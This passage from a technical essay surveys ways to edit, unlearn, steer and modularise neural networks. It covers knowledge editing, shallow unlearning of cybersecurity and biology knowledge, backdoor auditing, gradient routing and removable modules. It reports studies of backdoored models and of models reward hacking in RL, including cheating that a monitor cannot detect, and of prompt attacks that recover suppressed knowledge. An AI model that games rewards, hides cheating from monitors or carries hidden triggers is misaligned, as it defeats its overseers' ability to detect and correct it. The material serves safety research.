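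The side effect was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code for 35 more steps, with four examples per step, on either secure code or correct health advice. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The two behaviours were therefore partly separable, since health advice removed nearly all of the misaligned answers but less of the insecure coding.

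### Why one change affects other behaviours

Engineers knew a version of this problem before language models became widespread. In the mid-2010s, Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote about maintaining machine-learning systems and summarized the problem as "changing anything changes everything". A trained system mixes its inputs together, so removing one changes how much it relies on all the others.

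The hospital that wants to stop lower doses for one insurer's patients would run into this. Suppose the insurer's name lowers the dose by β₁ and the patient's address lowers it by β₂, with both inputs scaled to the same spread, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the engineers delete the name and retrain a simple linear model on the old prescriptions, the best new coefficient for the address is

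β₂ + ρβ₁

With β₁ = −40, β₂ = −5 and ρ = 0.9, deleting the other input changes the coefficient for the address from −5 to −41, so the unfairness moves to the address. The model has only two named inputs and anyone can read it, so the cause is learning from the old prescriptions, not the network's size or obscurity. A hand-structured system whose parts learn from the same data has the same weakness wherever related inputs reach the same part.

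Taken literally, the rule is too strong for language models, because fine-tuning left most features where they were. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effects, because a narrow change can affect a few features with a very wide influence. Wang and colleagues mention work by Turner and colleagues, who produced emergent misalignment with an adapter (a small add-on to a model's weights) that altered a single weight matrix in the simplest possible way.

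Editing a frozen network avoids the retraining problem but has side effects of its own. In knowledge editing, engineers rewrite one fact by changing a few weights directly. Meng and colleagues developed a well-known method of this kind in 2022 and used it, for example, to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A feed-forward layer multiplies its neurons' activations k by a matrix W to get its output. If the engineers want the output for "Eiffel Tower" to be v*, a simplified version of their edit is

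W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. For any other input, with activations k′, the output changes by

(v* − Wk)(k · k′) / (k · k)

If an input's activation k′ has no overlap with k, the edit doesn't affect that input. If the overlap is 0.2, the input receives a fifth of the change intended for the Eiffel Tower. Activations for the Louvre probably overlap with those for the Eiffel Tower much more than activations for a recipe do, so the damage should be worst for related facts. The full method uses statistics from ordinary text to protect common inputs, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

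### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. They added noise to the subject's name until the model could no longer answer, restored the original state at one layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Restoring certain middle layers helped most. They concluded that those layers held the fact, and edits there worked.

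In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) point out that a successful edit at the layer causal tracing identifies does not show that the edit had to be made there, that the layer was the best choice, or that editing works better where the tracing effect is stronger. They compared the strength of the tracing effect with the success of edits across facts and layers and found almost no relation, so tracing results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where it did not appear to be stored.

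Edits may work at layers other than those tracing identifies because the layers share a residual stream, so an edit to one layer can insert a new answer before the old one appears or outweigh it afterwards. This makes the network easier to control than tracing alone would suggest. It also makes removal harder, because an edit that outweighs the old answer may leave it intact. Hase and colleagues tested only one way of locating facts, so other methods may still help guide edits. For example, the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for verb agreement did control the verb.

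### Later layers that compensate

The third test is hard to apply because networks often compensate for a missing part. Suppose an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, adds 3 points to the score of the correct next word. When researchers switch it off, the score may fall by only 1 point because later layers make up the other 2. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2023 as the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

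A network can partly compensate for the removal of a component without being retrained, which is called self-repair. Some later components contribute more when an earlier one is removed. Others normally lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less when that score is already smaller. Part of the effect comes from rescaling rather than from other components. A transformer rescales its running state to a standard size before it computes the final scores, and removing one contribution usually makes the state smaller. If its size drops from 10 to 9, rescaling makes everything that remains count for 11% more. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that self-repair occurs in several families of models, but that it is incomplete and varies a great deal from one text to another.

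Because of self-repair, switching off the most important part may achieve little. Engineers can instead remove all the parts that supply a fact at once, if they can find them. Shone and Dunlap traced 18 facts to the neurons that supply them. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of the research, removing 15 of these facts required changing between 44 and 273 neurons per fact. After the researchers disabled the neurons that recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Borges was also a Latin American writer, so the model had apparently lost the fact but kept enough related knowledge to make a reasonable guess.

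*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that models could infer seemingly forgotten facts, even from related facts they held with low confidence. For example, a model that has lost the name of Ada Lovelace's father can still infer it if it retains the fact that Lord Byron's only legitimate child was called Ada. A database has the same problem when someone deletes one row and leaves others that imply it. A modular design would help engineers find the relevant entries, but they would still have to decide how many to delete.

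### Knowledge that remains after unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems. Methods for doing this after training are called unlearning. The simplest reverses the usual training step on the texts to be forgotten:

θ ← θ + η∇L(θ)

The plus sign makes the loss on those texts rise. The loss can rise without limit, so the procedure easily ruins the rest of the model. A gentler method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), compares the model with a copy from before unlearning. Let r be the probability the model now gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability the copy gives it. In a simple version, NPO multiplies each step by 2r/(1 + r). This factor is 1 at the start and about 0.18 when the answer has become ten times less likely, so the steps shrink as the model stops giving the answer.

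Neither loss measures whether the knowledge is gone, so a network can satisfy both while still computing the right answer and suppressing it just before the output.

Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that developers had tried to make forget dangerous facts about cybersecurity. On the usual test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the texts of the four answers, instead of to the letters A to D. According to 新智元, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had been able to answer before. Chance alone would put the right answer first only a quarter of the time, though some of the correct rankings could come from clues in the wording.

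Judging by the neurons, the knowledge was hidden in two ways. In some models, including those that did best on the usual exam, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger, setting off activity that disrupted the rest of the computation. In others, including those trained with NPO, the right answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. In several models the suppression depended on a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons, so it would be easy to undo.

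A second study reached a similar conclusion by testing a model with prompts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) taught a small Llama model about 200 invented authors, then used six methods to try to make it forget some of them. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) presented the work to a wider audience in November. Two of the methods changed only the prompt, and their results deteriorated sharply as the number of authors to forget grew. The other four changed the network's weights, and the researchers attacked these with prompts that a second language model wrote and refined. Forget quality in the table is a standard score that approaches 1 when the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions resembles that of a model that never saw the answers.

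| Method | Forget quality | Attacks that recovered information |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The best forget quality was nearly perfect, yet the attacks succeeded almost as often as they did without unlearning. The attack figures probably overstate how much the model remembered. An attack counted as a success if an automated judge gave it a score of only 0.2 out of 1, and a person who checked ten of the judge's decisions disagreed with three. Some successes may also be guesses. In one, the model correctly said that an invented author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never read about him could have guessed from his name. To separate memory from guessing, researchers would need to run the same attacks on a model that never saw the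 invented authors. When Gupta and colleagues asked the questions plainly in seven other languages, only 2.95% of answers counted as leaks, though they used a different measure.

On the other hand, research by a fellow of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, suggests that facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to unlearn than facts from pre-training. Gupta and colleagues used fine-tuned facts, whereas developers mostly want to remove facts from pre-training.

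Feng, Xu and colleagues object more generally, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, that some tests teach a model new information and then count it as something the model remembered. This objection applies mainly to tests that fine-tune the model again. Shone and Dunlap's ranking test is harder to dismiss because it only reads probabilities that the model already produces. However, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) surveys the field and concludes that there is no agreed way to tell suppression from real forgetting.

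Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on the threat. Suppression may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and wants to stop ordinary users from getting dangerous answers. It offers little protection against someone who downloads an open model and can alter its weights.

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to up to 98.7% of the test cases, although the original model could answer them. This is a worst case from a search for damage, so ordinary users would see far less of it, but standard benchmarks had not detected this damage. Working with readable features does not guarantee precision either. When researchers in another MATS project removed topics by intervening on features from sparse autoencoders,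 the side effects were at least as large as those of the existing method RMU.

The best evidence that more careful removal is possible comes from *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025). The weight update for a layer is built from two lists of numbers, the layer's activations a and the slope of the loss with respect to its output. Both contain a great deal that is common to all sorts of text. CIR finds the most common directions uᵢ and takes them out before it calculates the update:

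a′ = a − Σ (a · uᵢ)uᵢ

It does the same for the slopes. In the Eiffel Tower example, this corresponds to reducing the overlap between k and k′, so less of the change spills over to other inputs. When CIR was used to remove facts about biological hazards from Llama 3.1 8B, the drop in accuracy that remained after an attempt to recover them was 80 times as large as with the best competing method, while the model's loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.1%. The factor of 80 is partly due to how little of the competing method's effect survived the attack. The small increase in loss is more informative because it suggests that much of the usual damage comes from crude updates and does not have to happen in every network.

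### Steering a model as it runs

The addition that Wang and colleagues used to test features is also a practical tool for steering a model. Engineers can get a steering vector v without an autoencoder by averaging the running state over texts that have some quality, such as politeness, and subtracting the average over texts that lack it. Steering doesn't change the weights, so if it causes trouble, engineers can restore the original model by setting α to zero. After fine-tuning, they would need a saved copy.

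Shone and Dunlap found that the fixed pattern a single neuron adds to the running state can serve as a steering vector, and that it works about as well as trained vectors. In the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Yonatan Belinkov argued that changing selected neurons can precisely remove sensitive information and harmful behaviour, but that extending such techniques beyond simple tasks would require automation. A model's refusal behaviour can depend on a small part of the model, which makes it both easy to find and fragile.

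Steering does poorly on the second test when the push has to be strong. It adds the same vector to every token, whether or not the unwanted behaviour is about to occur, and a large enough α turns the output into nonsense. When Wang and colleagues looked for the strongest usable push, they allowed up to 10% incoherent answers, a rate a hospital could hardly accept in a dosing network.

Changing one behaviour without changing others also requires knowing what to target. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use steering to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. A direction derived from questions that Anthropic researchers had earlier used to detect such backdoors worked no better than random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the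 trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor does not normally know its trigger. Canale similarly found that retraining removed backdoors easily when the trigger was known but usually failed when it was not. Harabor and colleagues also noticed that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers.

### Finding hidden behaviour before changing it

If correction depends on knowing what to correct, an audit that reveals hidden behaviour is useful even when it repairs nothing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple audit of this kind. The researchers compared a model's activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. When they added the difference to the model's activations as a steering vector, the model produced text that resembled its fine-tuning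 data, so the change was detectable even on unrelated inputs.

Shone and Dunlap gave a harder task to an AI auditor, Claude Opus 5.5. It examined 68 adapters, of which ten were clean and 58 had hidden behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word that the model hinted at but denied knowing. The auditor examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. 新智元 reports that it identified the behaviour 40% of the time when it could only read the model's outputs. It succeeded 61% of the time when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% of the time when it had readings from individual neurons as well. One model had learned to discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the auditor's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but with the neuron readings the auditor identified it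 all three times.

Features can also give a warning before behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into otherwise correct training data. The toxic persona feature became noticeably stronger when 5% of the answers were wrong, but their behavioural tests found nothing until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

All these audits had an advantage that a real audit might lack. The researchers compared a model before and after brief, narrow training, so the unwanted change was likely to be among the largest differences between the two versions. Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward for this reason.

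### Whether a correction lasts

The neurons themselves seem fairly stable. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning mostly reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training, and Zhou and colleagues similarly found that the importance of neurons hardly changes after pre-training.

Corrections are less secure, because later training can bring an unwanted trait back by another route. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes two attempts to prevent emergent misalignment that had this problem. In one, researchers added a penalty for activating misalignment features, but the trait returned during a second pass through the training data. In the other, they penalised movement along the direction for a trait, and the network came to represent the trait along different directions. Goodfire had the same problem with its pirate texts.

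The paper's own method removes the relevant directions completely during training. For a single direction v of length 1, the operation is

h ← h − (h · v)v

which leaves nothing of h along v for later layers to read. The misalignment did not come back in a second pass. That is a promising result for the fourth test, but a second pass over one narrow dataset is a short trial compared with the repeated and varied updates that commercial models receive after release.

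## Training networks to have removable parts

Editing, unlearning and steering act on a network after training has spread its functions throughout the network. Developers could instead decide before training where a network will store a certain kind of knowledge, and later remove that knowledge by deleting that part. Such a network would still learn almost everything by general methods, in line with the bitter lesson, but it would contain a few modules that people had chosen.

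### What experts learn when nobody assigns them a subject

Mixture-of-experts models contain separate sub-networks, so it would be convenient if each expert covered one subject. The developers of Mixtral, an early open model of this kind, checked whether its router sent text from different sources to different experts, and found little systematic variation. They concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) warns that such a test can miss specialisation that cuts across the sources. For instance, an expert might handle a collection of very small, unrelated topics.

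*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts as specialists in narrow tasks that vary by layer. Experts in early layers mostly put word parts together, those in the middle handle syntax, deeper ones retrieve subject knowledge, and the last ones handle formatting. One expert in the model ERNIE deals with linking words such as "and" and "or". Zhou and colleagues found that words that occur in every domain explain part of the overlap between domains. Even on those words, however, two samples from the same domain shared more of their important neurons than samples from different domains did.

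This mixture is unsurprising, because training a router favours any division of labour among experts that lowers the loss, and an expert for the word "and" may lower it as much as an expert for virology. Developers who want one part to contain all of the network's knowledge of virology and nothing else have to train the network explicitly for that.

### Deciding where a network learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to control which parts of a network learn from which texts. In its simplest version, the training step for a parameter θⱼ on a text x becomes

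θⱼ ← θⱼ − η mⱼ(x) ∂L(x)/∂θⱼ

where the mask mⱼ(x) is 1 if the text may change that parameter and 0 if it may not. The network still uses all its parameters to process the text, so the mask restricts only what they learn from it.

Their first demonstration used a small network that compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers and then redraws the digit from them. The researchers let pictures of 0 to 4 shape only the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only the last 16. They then trained a new decoder to redraw all ten digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Ordinary training does not produce this separation. A network trained on only one of the two sets of digits can redraw the other set quite well.

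An alternative is filtering, which leaves the unwanted texts out of training. Filtering works best if the labels are complete, because the network never sees the subject. But any unwanted text the filter misses stays in the training data, and the network learns from it like any other. Gradient routing coped better with missing labels. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues confined what the model learned from one word, "California", to one entry of the running state. The same entry came to represent Sacramento, Oregon and Texas, which they had not routed there.

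Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They argue that once the chosen part has learned something useful from the labelled texts, it also helps predict similar unlabelled texts. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest learns less about the subject.

Their largest test showed how rough the early method was. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on texts about biological hazards. A little further training on ordinary text repaired most of the damage. They then retrained the model on two of the hazardous texts. At best, this brought the loss on hazardous texts to 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text.

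In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation cleaner with a variant called selective gradient masking. They reserved a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. Texts that a classifier confidently assigned to that subject could change only the reserved part. For some of the other texts, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining texts trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

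The researchers measured how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then trying to remove the Spanish. In one run they deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was below 1%. Leakage was lower in larger models, but even the largest was tiny by current standards, and Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from harmless biology.

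In a test closer to the real problem, researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Many articles on other subjects contain unlabeled biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model knew less biology than a model trained without the biology articles. It even knew less than a model trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking required about 5% more computation for the same general performance.

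The removal was also harder to undo than ordinary unlearning. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biology until they matched the biology performance of a model with nothing removed. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a network's internal representation of the unwanted texts, needed 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked model needed 92 million, as many as the model trained on the more strictly filtered data.

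### Modules that developers can switch on and off

A vaccine researcher may need the same virology that a developer wants to keep from the public. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each group of users. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* by giving a single network several removable modules, a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

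In every layer of a transformer, GRAM keeps a large feed-forward block as the core and adds a small block for each restricted subject. The output of this part of the layer is

y = E₁(h) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h), summed over the added modules i = 2, …, N

where h is the running state, E₁ is the core, and the switch mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. There is no router. During training the label of each batch of text sets the switches, and after training the developer sets them. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the core, and the batches worked as follows.

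| Batch | What runs | What the batch may change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core and, one time in five, a random module | Everything that runs |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the core half the time |

Running a random module on some of the general text trains the network to work with any combination of modules. After training, a developer can remove the virology module by setting its switch to 0 or deleting it from the file.

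Raw losses are hard to compare between subjects, so Roland and colleagues convert them into amounts of computation. They fit a curve to the falling loss of an ordinary model as it trains on all the data,

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for the subject. Reading the curve backwards gives the step L⁻¹(ℓ) at which the ordinary model had reached any loss ℓ. The compute ratio of another model on that subject is

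CR = L⁻¹(final loss of the other model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

A compute ratio of 1 means the other model is as good as the ordinary one, and a ratio of 0.5 means it is only as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training.

In a small network that Roland and colleagues trained on children's stories, four of the 48 topics had their own modules. With only the module for alien encounters switched on, the compute ratio was 0.99 for stories about aliens and 0.61 for stories about deadlines, one of the topics meant to be removed. A ratio of 0.61 means that if the ordinary model had trained for 10,000 steps, the network would be as good at deadline stories as that model was after 6,100. A model that never saw a deadline story scored 0.65, because most of what helps to predict a children's story is general knowledge of English. That model is therefore a fairer standard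 of comparison than zero. The ratio also magnifies small differences in loss. If α were 0.1 and s₀ negligible, a ratio of 0.61 would correspond to a loss only about 5% higher.

The effect is easy to see in the network's stories. In one prompt, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. In the network's continuation, he found a small glowing alien in his yard when the alien module was on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

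The large shared core turned out to be essential. DEMix, a design from 2021, also gives each subject its own expert but has no such core, so every expert must learn basic English from its own share of the stories. Its compute ratio on general stories was 0.25, compared with 0.94 for GRAM.

Virology texts can change the core. Roland and colleagues varied how often restricted topics did this in the story network. When the topics never changed the core, the compute ratio was 0.88 with the modules on and 0.69 with them off. When they always changed it, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89. A developer therefore has to trade off how well a module works against how little the core knows about that module's subject.

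#### Results on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

In the main test, the researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM nearly matched five separately filtered models, both on the subjects it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lose. With the virology module on, its compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. Several modules could run together without interfering with each other, so four modules give 16 possible combinations. Setting a module's switch between 0 and 1 gave the model partial ability in that subject and left its performance on general text unchanged.

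GRAM took as much computation to train as one ordinary model, a fifth of what the five filtered models needed combined. It also resisted fine-tuning about as well as they did. In the story network, fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed topics raised GRAM's average compute ratio on those topics from 0.77 to 0.86, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. For MaxEnt, a method of unlearning after training, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost complete recovery. An attacker with much more data would presumably recover more from either GRAM or a filtered model.

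The more surprising result came from a test at 400 million parameters, in which the researchers hid half the labels. The filtered model learned the restricted subjects from the unlabelled texts and reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on those subjects. GRAM, which trained all its parts on the unlabelled texts, reached only 0.60 with its modules off. Absorption would explain the difference, although Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly. On general text, GRAM's ratio was slightly lower than the filtered model's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

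When all the labels were available, a simpler method did about as well. It trains the core without the restricted subjects, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter for each subject. The adapters worked less well when several ran at once, and the method was no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. Roland and colleagues also tried building GRAM's modules as adapters, which made little difference. The separation therefore depends much more on which texts may change which parameters than on how the removable part is built.

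Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models kept performing well on general text and virology, while their compute ratio on the removed subjects fell. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general language from any text, whereas large ones also learn subject-specific material and so lose more when a subject is removed. The trend is encouraging because many safety methods get worse with scale. However, the two largest sizes had only one training run each, and the 5-billion-parameter run used a different way of combining updates.

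### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM has to be in place before the network learns a subject, so it can't be used on models that already exist. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method intended to relocate knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model has already learned. REX adds new experts to the model, moves hazardous knowledge into them and then deletes those experts.

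1. **Expansion.** For every expert i, the researchers count how often the router picks it for hazardous text and for general text, and calculate Δᵢ = fᵢ(hazardous) − fᵢ(general). In each layer they copy the eight experts with the largest difference. The copies become the target experts, and the researchers scale down the originals so that they compete less for hazardous text.
2. **Masking.** Hazardous text may change only the target experts, and general text only the original ones. On general text the target experts also get a score of −∞, so the router cannot pick them and the original experts have to do the work alone.
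3. **Routing losses.** Let z be the average share of the router's weight that goes to the target experts. On hazardous text, the router pays a penalty proportional to max(0, τ_h − z) if the share falls below a floor τ_h. On general text, it pays one proportional to max(0, z − τ_s) if the share exceeds a ceiling τ_s. A further penalty keeps the scores of the target experts too low for selection on general text, since even an expert with little weight still affects the output.
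4. **Excision.** The researchers delete the target experts and apply a light dose of RMU to what remains.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on three open models with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, and MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Removing the target experts from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B lowered its score on the biology part of WMDP by 48.4 points, from 80.8% to 32.4%, but lowered its MMLU score by only 2.9 points, from 80.1% to 77.2%. The original model had scored 82.4% on MMLU, so the whole procedure lowered that score by 5.2 points.

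Less of the knowledge had moved than the drop of 48.4 points suggests. When the researchers deleted the target experts without then applying RMU, the model still scored 62.9%, so the original experts and the shared parts had kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The deletion still removed something specific to those experts. In Intern-S2, another of the three models, deleting the target experts lowered the score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random lowered it only to 78.9%.

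REX did best after further training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, from which they had taken out the life sciences. These are the scores of Qwen3.5 on hazardous biology:

| Treatment | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU, best of nine competing methods before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, fine-tuned after deleting the target experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
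| REX, fine-tuned with the target experts, which are then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The competing method lost most of its effect even though nobody was trying to undo it. REX held the score to 42.8% because the target experts were present during fine-tuning and absorbed much of the subject knowledge in the new texts. Only the developer can do this, before release, because the public version no longer contains those experts. The 63.0% is therefore probably a better guide to how well the removal lasts when other people fine-tune the model. The results also varied between models and subjects. Intern-S2 ended at 55.0% on biology even with the better procedure, while Qwen3.5 stayed close to guessing on cybersecurity, at 27.3%.

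### Overlap, labels, scale and engineering

A removable module does well on the first test for an intervention point, since developers choose where the function goes. The second test, changing the function without harming others, is harder when subjects overlap. Cloud and colleagues note that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is general biology. In the REX experiments, ten subjects related to biology and health made up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the lost points. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% on those subjects after REX, compared with 85.8% after RMU alone. On all other subjects, the two scores were within a point of each other.

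A better training method may reduce such losses but cannot eliminate them if a question about vaccines and a question about weapons have the same answer. A hand-structured database has the same limitation.

All these methods also need labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant texts, but only 44% of the texts it flags are hazardous. Absorption makes up for some missing labels, but developers still have to decide before or during training which subjects get a module, so a danger that nobody thought of would end up in the core. They can give modules to a fair number of subjects. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of separate topics in the story network from 4 to 20, performance on general stories stayed about the same, and performance on removed topics remained well below performance on retained ones.

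Removing knowledge from a model does not stop a user from supplying it in the prompt, for example by pasting in a virology textbook. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be as vulnerable to this as models trained on filtered data. A more capable model could presumably do more with the textbook.

The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than 500 times as many. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, which may not show whether a model could still help someone carry out an attack. They also don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation. REX offers some evidence from larger models, but its fine-tuning used written examples, not reinforcement learning.

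The engineering is also harder than the layer formula suggests. Large training runs add up the updates from many small batches before changing any parameter. The simpler version of GRAM requires all the batches in one sum to follow the same rule about what they may change. A more elaborate version combines batches that follow different rules and keeps the updates for each module separate. In a model with 200 million parameters, switching to the elaborate version raised the compute ratio on the retained subjects from 0.75 to 1.11. Roland and colleagues concede that frontier developers may prefer to avoid such complications. Developers might accept a few per cent more computation for a dangerous subject, but competitive pressure would discourage them from adding many such modules.

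### Isolating a disposition

A classifier can recognise virology texts, but nobody has a comparable body of text for a disposition such as the willingness to break a promise when a grader would approve. To isolate a disposition with gradient routing, researchers need another source of labels, and so far they have used behaviour.

Cloud and colleagues tried this with an agent on a five-by-five grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but the reward function detected which of the two it had reached in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which squares were observed. An agent penalized for observed visits to the ghost learned to avoid it only when observed. The researchers then trained an agent with two experts, using observed visits to the diamond to train one and observed visits to the ghost to train the other. With only the diamond expert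 active, the agent avoided the ghost even on unobserved squares. With 5% of squares observed, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods did with six times as many. The test environment was very small, and the method requires that an agent still behave sensibly after losing one of its experts.

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language models that learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. They add two adapters to a model, one of which they plan to discard. Attempts that a monitor flags as cheating can change only that adapter, while all other attempts change both. The monitor's flags never affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by learning to deceive the monitor.

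In one of their toy tasks, the model answers simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and the reward mistakenly gives extra points for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detects "actually" but misses "indeed". The model switched to "indeed" when the researchers used the monitor to deduct points, but the finished model largely stopped using either word when they used it to route the updates. In a harder task, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with deductions cheated in about 26% of attempts, all in ways the monitor could not detect. With routing, the cheating rate was close to zero after the researchers removed the adapter, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems honestly than before training.

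In the harder task, the method may have worked because training does little to push a model toward new kinds of cheating once one kind already earns the reward. But if the model comes to cheat every time, it never produces an honest solution for the other adapter to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the adapter that the developers discard. The researchers chose simple blind spots for the monitors in these experiments, and the blind spots of real monitors may be harder to deal with.

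The hospital could use the same approach for the insurer whose patients got lower doses, because its records are already labeled by insurer. Engineers could let those patients' records train only a removable module and then delete the module, leaving a core that had learned its doses mostly from other patients. But leaving the records out of training would achieve much the same thing, and either way the network would lose what it could have learned from those records about unusual illnesses.

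A goal is harder to isolate than a behaviour because the wrong goal may not produce any behaviour that a monitor could flag. In CoinRun, seeking the coin and running to the right looked the same during training, so no monitor could have sorted the episodes by goal. Moving the coin in some levels would have distinguished the two goals, but that change largely fixed the agent without any module. Similarly, a monitor has nothing to flag in a reward-seeking language model until the grader's scores differ from what the developers want.

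A disposition also depends on knowledge that a good model needs. A model has to understand deception to recognise a fraudulent email, so deleting that knowledge would make it more gullible as well as less able to lie. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes keeping such abilities in separate modules and monitoring when a model uses them together with dangerous knowledge, but nobody has tested the idea.

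Absorption may work for motives too. Ward and colleagues found that the adapter they removed sometimes produced other kinds of cheating in other tasks, which suggests that it had learned something more general than one trick. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the bad ones. When prompted to cheat, the finished model never did so in 99 tasks, while the original model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated in about 30% of them. This was a single training run, and a model that refuses to cheat on request could still be reward-seeking. A more direct test would take a model known to be reward-seeking, route its flagged cheating into a module, and delete that module. Researchers could then use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to see whether the rest of the network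 still follows the grader.

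## Forcing information through readable steps

Gradient routing controls where a network stores what it learns. Engineers can instead control what passes between a network's stages by making the network express an intermediate result in a form people can read. The stages may stay as hard to understand as before, but a person can check the intermediate result, and perhaps correct it, before it affects the answer.

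### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts and then works out its answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried the design on knee x-rays. One network, g, turns an x-ray x into scores ĉ for ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A small second network, f, turns the scores into a grade ŷ from 0 to 3 for the severity of the patient's arthritis:

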